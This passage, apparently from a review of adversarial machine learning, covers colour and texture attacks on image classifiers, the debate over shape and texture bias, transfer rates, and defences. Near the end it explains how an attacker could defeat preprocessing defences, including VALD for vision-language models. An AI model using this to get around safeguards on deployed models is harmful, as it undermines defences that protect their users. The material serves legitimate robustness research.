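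No study seems to have directly tested whether boundaries between colours of equal lightness are especially misleading to classifiers. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) presents evidence that standard convolutional networks do not reliably detect edges independently of colour, so a change of colour alone could plausibly disturb what they extract from a picture. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that a convolutional network represents dark colours similarly even when their hues look different to people. Lightness therefore affects how well such a network separates hues, but neither result shows that equal-lightness boundaries are especially misleading.

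A direct test could run the attack under two rules. The first would allow new colour boundaries only where the lightness already changes, and the second would allow the same number only on surfaces of even lightness. If the hypothesis is right, the attack should need smaller colour changes under the second rule.

### The shape of one class with the texture of another

For texture, Bhattad and colleagues could cite *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which describes an experiment with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, though a person still sees a cat.

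The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 broad categories such as "bear", "bottle" and "truck", and 48 texture images, three per category. For man-made objects, a texture could be a picture filled with many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks tested had classified every one of these images correctly. Style transfer then combined the photographs with the textures to make 1,280 cue-conflict images.

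People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks saw the same images, and a program converted their 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. The main result is the share of shape answers,

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

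| Viewer or network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A ResNet-50's preference for texture depends on the images it is trained on. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The new network's shape share was 81%.

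They also tested networks that can only use small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs instead, the figure was only 10.0%. Very local patterns are therefore enough to identify many ImageNet photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet has little need to learn global shape.

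tAdv seemed to confirm this account. It uses nearly the same technique as the cue-conflict images, but it stops while the photograph still looks normal. If classifiers mainly follow texture, a small amount of another class's texture should be enough to change the label.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They raise three objections to the cue-conflict images:

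1. The "texture" includes other cues. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat with chair texture may be responding to bits of chair.
2. The texture fills the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class.
3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape.

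The objections about colour and background apply to tAdv too, because it can tint a picture and changes the whole of it.

Burgert and colleagues also object to tests that force a network to choose between cues. A network might follow texture over shape when the two conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if the network relies more on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

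Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles removed global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as a dog's ear or a car's wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The test used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons.

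The table shows each model's remaining accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on image-text pairs.

| Viewer or network | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
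| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 27.6% for the standard ResNet-50 is the strongest evidence against the texture account. Shuffling the tiles leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well. Training explains much of the weakness, since the same architecture kept 61.8% when trained with a modern procedure that used more varied images. But MobileNetV3 also had modern training and kept only 21.7%, so training does not explain all of it.

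Shuffling removes shape, but it also creates straight edges where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing only them on otherwise intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 with the edges alone and 0.069 with the full shuffle. The artificial edges could account for about half of the loss at that grid size, although they also interrupt some real contours.

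The 16 broad categories may also understate the importance of texture, since telling a dog from a truck takes less surface detail than telling two breeds of retriever apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which Bhattad and colleagues used in their attacks, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more, but the loss from removing texture was considerable.

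### Natural, medical and satellite images

The importance of colour depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five sets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Shuffling tiles did the most damage on everyday photographs, where removing texture or colour had little effect once the network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

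Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical sets, which include skin lesions, blood cells and tissue samples. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. The satellite networks depended on texture more than the others did, which makes sense because classes such as farmland or residential areas have a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. These networks also lost accuracy without colour.

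These results suggest that recolouring could be especially effective against a classifier for tissue samples. However, pathologists use colour too, so a recoloured sample may no longer have the same correct label, which makes it harder to say that the classifier has made an error.

### The dispute in 2026

Other groups have found support for some of the objections to the cue-conflict images, but have also questioned Burgert and colleagues' method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people name the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People in the original experiment may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not identify the texture.

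Kim and colleagues also point out that the shape share doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that names the shape in 80% of pictures and the texture in 20% has the same share as one that names them in 8% and 2%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all the labels, the answers matched the shape of a cue-conflict image 4% of the time, its texture 21% of the time, and neither in most cases.

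They built a replacement set that shows each cue separately, with shapes from ten classes and textures from ten others. On this set, a ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 (0.5 means no preference), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the 0.49 figure depends on which classes were chosen. If the ten texture classes had been harder to recognise, the same network would have appeared to prefer shape.

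*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) challenges Burgert and colleagues, arguing that a drop in accuracy depends both on how much the network needs a cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Burgert and colleagues used alterations of unequal strength. By their own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape.

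Jiang and colleagues therefore compare alterations that do similar damage to the differences between categories. They describe each picture by a fixed set of simple image features, without using the networks under test, and calculate

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the categories are, and $S_W$ measures how spread out the pictures are within each category. If $J$ falls from 2 to 1, the damage index SDI is 0.5.

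In one test, a Gaussian blur removed texture and an elastic warp distorted shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that texture is the more important cue.

Matching the damage is probably not the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. At one representative setting, chosen without matching the damage, a ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy after blurring (64.1%) than after warping (72.3%), and so did three of the other four convolutional networks. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of its effect may come from lost shape. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the index to only 800 pictures with up to 512 dimensions, so it may partly measure any departure from those exact pictures rather than a loss of information about the category.

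It is therefore unclear whether standard convolutional networks depend more on texture or on local shape, and the answer may change with the definition of each. A patch of fur contains short edges, which researchers may count as texture in one study and as local shape in another. The two studies' findings on colour do agree. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, converting pictures to greyscale reduced every network's accuracy less than blurring or warping did, and the ResNet-50 kept 87.6%.

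### Sensitivity and reliance

A standard ResNet-50 recognises most photographs in greyscale, yet cAdv can make it give almost any label by changing only the colours. These findings are compatible because cAdv tests whether a classifier is sensitive to colour, meaning that some change of colour alters its answer, and the greyscale experiments test whether it relies on colour, meaning that it recognises ordinary photographs less well without it.

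A classifier can be vulnerable to colour changes even if colour rarely changes its decisions on ordinary photographs. Suppose a simple classifier distinguishes cars from fish by a score, and a positive total means "car". A car's outline adds 3 points and a fish's outline subtracts 3. The classifier also adds 0.1 times each of 100 colour values, which are all either +1 or −1. If these values vary independently in ordinary photographs, they typically shift the total by only about 1 point, and they outweigh the outline in roughly one picture in a thousand. In greyscale, every colour value is 0 and the classifier is always right, so it does not rely on colour. But an attacker who sets all 100 values to −1 subtracts 10 points, which lowers a car's score from 3 to −7 and makes the classifier label it a fish.

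cAdv searches for such a combination of colours, so its success rate is evidence of sensitivity. Conventional attacks succeed just as often, and nobody would conclude from this alone that the network uses faint noise to recognise ordinary photographs.

cAdv's fixed lightness makes the difference easy to see. A photograph and its recoloured copy have almost the same greyscale version, so a classifier should give nearly the same answer for both once the colour is gone, and that answer will usually be right. The information that identifies the car is still in the recoloured picture, but the new colours outweigh it.

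The colours an attack finds are more informative than its success rate. A green tint in images altered to be classified as golf carts suggests that the classifier associates green with golf carts, but it doesn't show how much that association contributes when the classifier recognises a real golf cart.

### Experiments that could separate them

A useful experiment would run cAdv towards "golf cart" while preventing any pixel from moving closer to the usual colours of golf-cart photographs. Any restriction makes an attack harder, so a control run would forbid an equally large range of unrelated colours. If only the ban on typical colours weakened the attack, those colours would be contributing to the error. The size of the colour change needed would be a better measure than the success rate, which may stay close to 100% in both runs.

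Bhattad and colleagues tested tAdv with textures from random images instead of images of the target class. It still succeeded 99.67% of the time on ResNet-50, 99.72% on DenseNet-121 and 96.16% on VGG19. These rates are close to those with the nearest image of the target class, so the attack hardly needs a texture source from that class to change the label. The success of tAdv is therefore poor evidence that classifiers identify a class by its texture. However, the test doesn't fully exclude target-class texture, because the adversarial loss can add it by itself. A stricter test would stop the image's Gram matrices from moving closer to those of the target class.

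The opposite experiment would supply the typical cue without any gradient from the classifier. tAdv without its adversarial loss did this at the usual texture weight and changed a quarter of the labels to the target, which is better evidence for an effect of texture than the rates near 100%. But the transfer can also carry over colours, so researchers should repeat the experiment with the original $a$ and $b$ values restored after the transfer. To test colour, they could give photographs of cars the average palette of either golf-cart photographs or an unrelated class, and compare how often the label changes to "golf cart".

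Measuring reliance requires removing the cue from real photographs of the target class, which neither experiment would do. If the classifier relies on green to recognise golf carts, it should miss more of them in greyscale or when they stand on sand. Burgert and colleagues ran the greyscale test on every ImageNet class. The classes they list as unusually dependent on colour include sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, none of which has one typical colour. A class can therefore lose accuracy in greyscale for reasons other than the loss of a typical colour, for instance because colour helps to separate the object from its background.

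## How far do the attacks carry over to other models, and which defences reduce them?

An attacker without the victim model's gradients has to rely on transfer to use cAdv or tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues generated adversarial images against ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121 and VGG19. The table compares cAdv and tAdv with two conventional attacks and a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

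| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| Spatial attack | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| cAdv$_4$ | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| tAdv$^1_{250}$ | 24.5% | 34.8% |

cAdv and tAdv transferred roughly one and a half to three times as often as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Even so, about two thirds of the pictures or more failed against a model they were not made for. The caption of the published table leaves some doubt about which network is the source and which is the victim, but swapping the two would affect every attack in the same way.

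The advantage over conventional attacks may come as much from the size of the changes as from their kind. Bhattad and colleagues credit the "large and structured perturbations", but the largest pixel change made by the conventional attacks in this comparison averaged only about 13 steps out of 255. The enlarged gradient-step attacks that they showed to human viewers would have been a better comparison, but they give no transfer figures for those.

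VGG19 is also not a fully independent test of how well tAdv transfers, because the attack uses a VGG19 to measure texture. Its images therefore already match another photograph in features that this network computes. This may have helped tAdv transfer to VGG19, although cAdv has no such link and also transferred slightly better to VGG19 than to DenseNet-121.

Collins and colleagues offer an explanation of transfer that could apply to colour. They suggest that classifiers often make the same errors on unaltered photographs because each model independently learns the same misleading cues. If several classifiers have learned to associate golf carts with grass, a green tint could push all of them towards "golf cart". Nobody seems to have checked whether the cAdv pictures that transfer are the ones with colours typical of the target class.

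### Compressing and smoothing the picture

The easiest defences to apply alter the picture before the classifier receives it. One is JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding fine patterns more coarsely because people are less sensitive to fine detail.

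Suppose an attack adds a checkerboard to an even grey surface by alternately raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 3 steps out of 255. The checkerboard has a strength of about 20, which JPEG compression at quality 75 with the standard tables rounds to the nearest multiple of 50. That is zero, so the pattern disappears. If the attack instead raises the whole block by 3 steps, the strength of the even tone changes by 24. JPEG rounds this strength to the nearest multiple of 8, and the shift survives intact because 24 is a multiple of 8.

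Feature squeezing is a family of similar treatments. One reduces the number of levels for each colour value. Using 4 bits gives 16 levels, 17 steps apart, and using 5 bits gives 32 levels, about 8 steps apart. Others smooth the picture. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, which removes isolated outliers. Non-local means averages each pixel with nearby pixels that have similar surroundings.

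Bhattad and colleagues applied these treatments to adversarial images made to fool ResNet-50, then ran the treated images through the same network. The table shows the share that still fooled it.

| Treatment | Gradient steps | Carlini and Wagner | cAdv$_4$ | tAdv$^1_{250}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 12.7% | 11.5% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| 4 bits per value | 28.6% | 12.0% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
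| 5 bits per value | 86.7% | 30.5% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| 2 by 2 smoothing | 34.3% | 22.0% | 34.3% | 54.9% |
| 3 by 3 smoothing | 21.6% | 14.5% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
| Non-local means | 29.3% | 18.5% | 54.6% | 40.6% |

The smoothness of cAdv's changes explains some of these results. Non-local means averages a recoloured patch mostly with other parts of the same patch, which have the same new colour, so the shift remains. tAdv's finer patterns survive JPEG compression and non-local means less well than cAdv's changes, but far better than those of the conventional attacks, presumably because tAdv's changes are larger and repeat across a surface instead of varying at random.

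Other results fit less well. cAdv does no better than gradient steps under 2 by 2 smoothing, and it does worse when colours are reduced to 5 bits per channel. The 5-bit result is probably due to the size of the changes that gradient steps make. At 5 bits, the colour levels are about 8 units apart, so a change of 13 units can still register. At 4 bits, they are 17 units apart, and rounding often erases the change. It is less clear why 2 by 2 smoothing stops more cAdv pictures than 3 by 3 smoothing does. More than half of the cAdv$_4$ pictures also stop fooling the classifier after JPEG compression, although the recolouring must still be plainly visible. Evidently, a large change in colour can move a picture only just across the boundary between two labels.

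Bhattad and colleagues do not report how often ResNet-50 misclassifies unattacked photographs after the same treatments, so we do not know how much each one reduces ordinary accuracy.

More importantly, they made all these pictures against an undefended classifier and added the defence afterwards. The figures therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the defence or does not respond to it. An attacker who expects JPEG compression can include it in the search, using a smooth approximation of the rounding so that gradients pass through, and keep only pictures that still work after compression. Such an attack should succeed more often than the table shows.

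Attacks that use no gradients, such as ColorFool, are even simpler to adapt to a defence, because the attacker can run the search on the defended system and observe its labels. Shamsabadi and colleagues report that ColorFool remains effective against filters and adversarial training, and that its images are harder to detect than those of norm-bounded attacks.

### A network trained against pixel changes

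Bhattad and colleagues also tested the pictures made against ResNet-50 on two versions of the larger ResNet-152, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. The adversarially trained version was misled by 12.5% of the cAdv$_4$ pictures and 2.1% of the usual tAdv pictures, compared with 1.4% for the conventional attacks. It resisted most of the pictures, but comparison with the ordinary version shows that little of this resistance was due to adversarial training.

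| Attack on ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv$_1$ | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| cAdv$_2$ | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| cAdv$_4$ | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| cAdv$_8$ | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| tAdv$^1_{250}$ | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| tAdv$^3_{250}$ | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| tAdv$^1_{1000}$ | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| tAdv$^3_{1000}$ | 22.3% | 6.9% |

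Most cAdv images fail against the defended network because they don't transfer to a ResNet-152, whether or not it is defended. For two of the four variants, the defended network does slightly worse than the ordinary one. Adversarial training appears to help against tAdv, whose success rate falls by about 70% to 80%. A network trained to ignore fine pixel changes may also respond less to fine texture, but that training includes nothing like a broad shift in colour.

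The figures for the conventional attacks probably reflect only photographs that the networks would have misclassified anyway, since two different attacks have exactly the same rate on each network, to two decimal places. Pictures made with gradient steps misled DenseNet-121 in 17.3% of cases but the ordinary ResNet-152 in only 1.1%, which is odd because ResNet-152 is more similar to ResNet-50. The two experiments may have counted successes differently.

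A direct attack is a harder test of a defended model. In the *SCOOTER* experiments, cAdv used the gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and succeeded 30.8% of the time, though any wrong label counted as a success.

### Training on recoloured pictures

If adversarial training against pixel changes doesn't prepare a model for new colours, the model can be trained on new colours instead. Laidlaw and Feizi did this with ReColorAdv, their attack that applies one colour function to the whole picture. They took a ResNet-32 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 50 passes through the data, attacking half the images in each batch. They trained other copies against pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, against spatial changes, and against combinations of attacks. In the table, higher accuracy means a better defence.

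| Training | Untouched | ReColorAdv | Pixel changes | Spatial changes | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Against ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Against pixel changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Against all three together | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

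Training against ReColorAdv lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.5 points and raised accuracy under that attack from 3.0% to 45.8%, but it gave almost no protection against the other attacks. Training against pixel changes lowered clean accuracy by more than twice as much and defended slightly better even against ReColorAdv. TRADES, which also trains against pixel changes but explicitly balances accuracy on clean and attacked pictures, did best. Its classifier was apparently a larger network, which may explain part of the difference.

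This seems to contradict the ResNet-152 results, where training against pixel changes gave no protection against recolouring. The results probably differ because the attacks make changes of different sizes. ReColorAdv can move a colour by at most 0.06 along each axis of its colour space, so its pictures are not far from those used in training against pixel changes, whereas the largest change in a cAdv$_4$ picture averages 0.448, or 114 steps out of 255.

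Converting pictures to greyscale does not stop ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that makes this conversion first, and its accuracy fell to 88.3% on untouched pictures and 4.1% under the attack. Additional training against ReColorAdv raised accuracy under attack to 38.9%, still lower than the colour version's. The conversion fails because ReColorAdv also changes lightness, which greyscale pictures retain, and the attack can be directed entirely at that.

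cAdv leaves lightness fixed, so greyscale conversion ought to be a strong defence against the attack as it stands, at a cost of a few points of accuracy, though Bhattad and colleagues did not test it. It would do little against tAdv, which changes lightness freely, or against an attacker who switches to a method such as ALA. It would also be useless for tasks in which colour is part of the answer.

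### Training against anything that looks similar

Training against one attack at a time leaves the model open to the next. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train against every change that people would not notice. Since they could not ask people at each step, they measured the difference between two pictures with LPIPS, a distance based on the responses inside a neural network:

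$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ lists the network's responses to picture $x$ at every layer, with the responses at each position scaled to form a vector of length 1. If two filters respond with 3 and 4 at some position, the scaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the responses to 6 and 8 leaves the scaled values unchanged. Changing the responses from 3 and 4 to 4 and 3 gives scaled values of 0.8 and 0.6, a distance of about 0.28 in a network with only that position and layer.

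Perceptual adversarial training then looks for the weights that do best in the worst case within a fixed distance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x',x) \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

For each training photograph $x$ with label $y$, an attack searches for the altered picture $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss. One version measures the distance with the classifier being trained, and another uses a separate, older network, AlexNet.

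Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by showing people an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. That is a strong result for comparing attacks, but it does not show that the distance predicts what people notice in a single picture.

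The main test used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. Laidlaw and colleagues ran five attacks on each network: pixel changes under two norms, spatial changes, changes to the JPEG coding, and ReColorAdv. The last column gives the share of pictures each network classified correctly under all five.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Untouched | ReColorAdv | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
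| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Against ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Against $L_\infty$ changes | 81.7% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Against $L_2$ changes | 75.3% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Perceptual training gave the best accuracy against the five attacks without using any of them in training, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Someone worried only about ReColorAdv would do better to train against it, which gave 69.3% accuracy under that attack here, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, perceptual training reached 71.0% under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for training against the attack itself, so training against a specific attack does not always protect best against it.

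Laidlaw and colleagues also developed a stronger attack that searches directly within the LPIPS limit. It reduced the better of the two perceptually trained ImageNet-100 networks to 2.4% accuracy. Perceptual training makes the networks much harder to fool with the five older attacks, but an attack designed around LPIPS still fools them easily.

They did not test cAdv or tAdv. Their defence is meant for changes people do not notice, but *SCOOTER* participants easily noticed cAdv's changes, at least in pictures made against a robust model. Extending the distance far enough to include such pictures would probably lower accuracy on unaltered pictures further.

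### Training on several changes at once

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, took a more explicit approach. They chose six kinds of change (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and small pixel changes) and trained a network on pictures that combine them. An attacked picture has the form

$$x' = A_n\big(\cdots A_2(A_1(x;\, \delta_1);\, \delta_2) \cdots;\, \delta_n\big)$$

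where each $A_k$ is one kind of change and $\delta_k$ its strength. The order matters. Adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. The attack therefore searches for the most harmful order as well as the most harmful strengths. It adjusts each strength with gradient steps, as a conventional attack adjusts pixels, and keeps it within a fixed range.

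Training from scratch on these combinations was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already trained against pixel changes. For ImageNet, they chose the order at random to save time, but training still took about three days on 64 GPUs. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

| Training | Untouched | Hue | Hue and saturation | Hue, saturation and pixels | All six |
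|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| Against combined changes | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 19.2% | 11.8% |

Training on combined changes has little benefit against colour shifts alone. Under a hue attack, the network trained this way is 51.0% accurate and the ordinary one 50.9%. The attack lowers the trained network's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 25 for the ordinary network, but the trained network is already 16 points less accurate on untouched photographs. This training would therefore be a poor choice against an attacker who could change only the hue, but it helps when small pixel changes are also possible, since these reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

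The network trained only against pixel changes does worse than the undefended one under both colour attacks, partly because its accuracy is lower before any attack. But it also loses a larger share of that accuracy to the hue attack, 39% compared with 33%. As with cAdv, training against small pixel changes does not help when a colour shift is large. Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack applies one shift to the whole picture, and they did not test colour changes that vary from object to object.

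### Certificates for colour shifts

A defence that survives every known attack might still fail against a new one. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated range alters the label. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives such proofs for shifts of hue, saturation and lightness.

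Testing many hue shifts cannot prove that a network is robust across a continuous range, because a network that answers correctly at 30° and 30.0001° could still fail somewhere in between. Older verification tools handle continuous ranges, but they require limits on each pixel's values. One could give such a tool the range of red, green and blue values that each pixel takes as the hue shifts. The tool would then also have to rule out errors on pictures in which one pixel turns green while its neighbour turns purple, which a single hue shift can never produce. Because of these extra cases, the proof fails for almost any useful range of shifts.

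Mohapatra and colleagues instead place an extra layer in front of the network. Its input is the shift $\epsilon$ and its output is the shifted picture $g_x(\epsilon)$, so that the tool has only one number to consider. They look for the largest $\delta$ such that

$$f_c\big(g_x(\epsilon)\big) > f_j\big(g_x(\epsilon)\big) \quad \text{whenever } |\epsilon| \le \delta$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for the label it gives the original picture and $f_j$ its score for a wrong label. Red, green and blue values follow straight-line segments as the hue changes. From red to yellow, for instance, the green value rises steadily while the red value stays the same. Ordinary network units can reproduce such segments exactly. The method then divides the range into smaller intervals and certifies each one, which makes the estimates tighter.

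The table compares the average certified shift with the smallest shift at which a fine grid search found an error. The true limit lies between the two. Hue is in degrees, converted from a scale of 0 to 6, and saturation runs from 0 to 1.

| Network | Hue, certified | Hue, error found | Saturation, certified | Saturation, error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 58° | 87° | 0.314 | 0.342 |
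| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 108° | 118° | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 139° | 143° | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Traffic signs, trained on shifted pictures | 144° | 148° | 0.458 | 0.467 |

The certified hue shift was less than 1° for all four networks when all pixels shared one limit, and rose to between about 1.7° and 5.5° when each pixel had its own. These higher values were mostly close to the smallest hue shift at which the attack succeeded.

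Certification does not change the network, so it does not lower accuracy, but the networks that the method can handle are less accurate to begin with. The CIFAR-10 models classify 60% to 70% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 92.2% for Laidlaw and Feizi's ResNet-32. The tests used 200 pictures and randomly chosen target labels, so the average ranges may be smaller when any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

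For traffic signs, a large certified range may not be desirable. A hue shift of 139° turns a red border green, and people might disagree about whether the sign still means the same thing.

These certificates cover only a single shift, so they do not apply to cAdv, which can choose different colours for different parts of a picture and may adjust up to 150,528 numbers. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) extends certification to richer changes, including weather effects and style transfer. Its system, GCERT, represents each kind of change as a direction in the compressed space of a generative model and certifies movement along that direction. This comes closer to covering tAdv, but tAdv adjusts pixels directly, and its pictures need not lie on any of the certified directions.

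### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Most of these defences work best against the changes they were designed for. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests models only on attacks absent from their training. They introduced four new attacks for it and found that existing defences gave little protection. Hsiung and colleagues describe the benchmark's attacks as including JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor (striped noise) perturbations. None of these four recolours objects or transfers a texture from another photograph, so a good score on them would not show how well a model resists cAdv or tAdv.

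Rankings based on pixel changes are also a poor guide to how models rank against combined attacks. Hsiung and colleagues took the ten best CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard for $L_\infty$ attacks and ranked them again under their own combined attacks. The rank correlation was only 0.36 to 0.38, where 1 means the same order. With ten models these values are imprecise, but they give little reason to expect the best model on one test to be the best on the other.

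*VALD*, a recent defence for captioners and other vision-language models, checks the input instead of retraining the model. It makes ten altered versions of each picture by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression, then compares their image-encoder outputs with that of the original. If the outputs are similar enough, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the model captions all eleven pictures, and a second check compares the captions. If they differ a lot, a separate language model merges them, keeping what most of them mention and dropping what appears in only one or two.

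The defence VALD works well on the attacks it was tested against. With the captioning model LLaVA, the average similarity between generated and human captions was 0.722 on untouched photographs. The MF-ii attack lowered it to 0.268, and VALD brought it back to 0.716. VALD did not worsen captions of untouched photographs, while a competing defence based on adversarial training lowered their score to 0.672. About 95% of untouched photographs pass VALD's first check, which adds 0.1 seconds to a captioning time of 1.8 seconds. A photograph that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds.

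None of the three attacks in these tests recolours or retextures the picture, and the design gives reason to doubt that it would stop attacks that do. The first check assumes that cropping, blurring or compression will disturb an attack. That assumption suits faint perturbations, but cAdv's broad patches of colour can survive these changes, so the ten altered versions may agree with the original. Merging the captions would have the same problem. If recolouring makes a captioner mistake a car for a fish in nearly every version, a majority rule keeps the fish. *VALD* reports this kind of failure on a noisy picture of two motorcycles, where the captions for most versions included a third motorcycle and the final caption did too.

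A defence may fail if the attack already accounts for it. M-Attack, one of the three attacks tested, uses cropping while it searches for its perturbation. Against it, a version of VALD that relied on crops alone scored 0.359, compared with 0.360 without any defence. The full mixture of treatments raised the score to 0.673. An attacker could respond by including the whole mixture in the search. cAdv would be a natural starting point because its changes already survive some of those treatments without adaptation.
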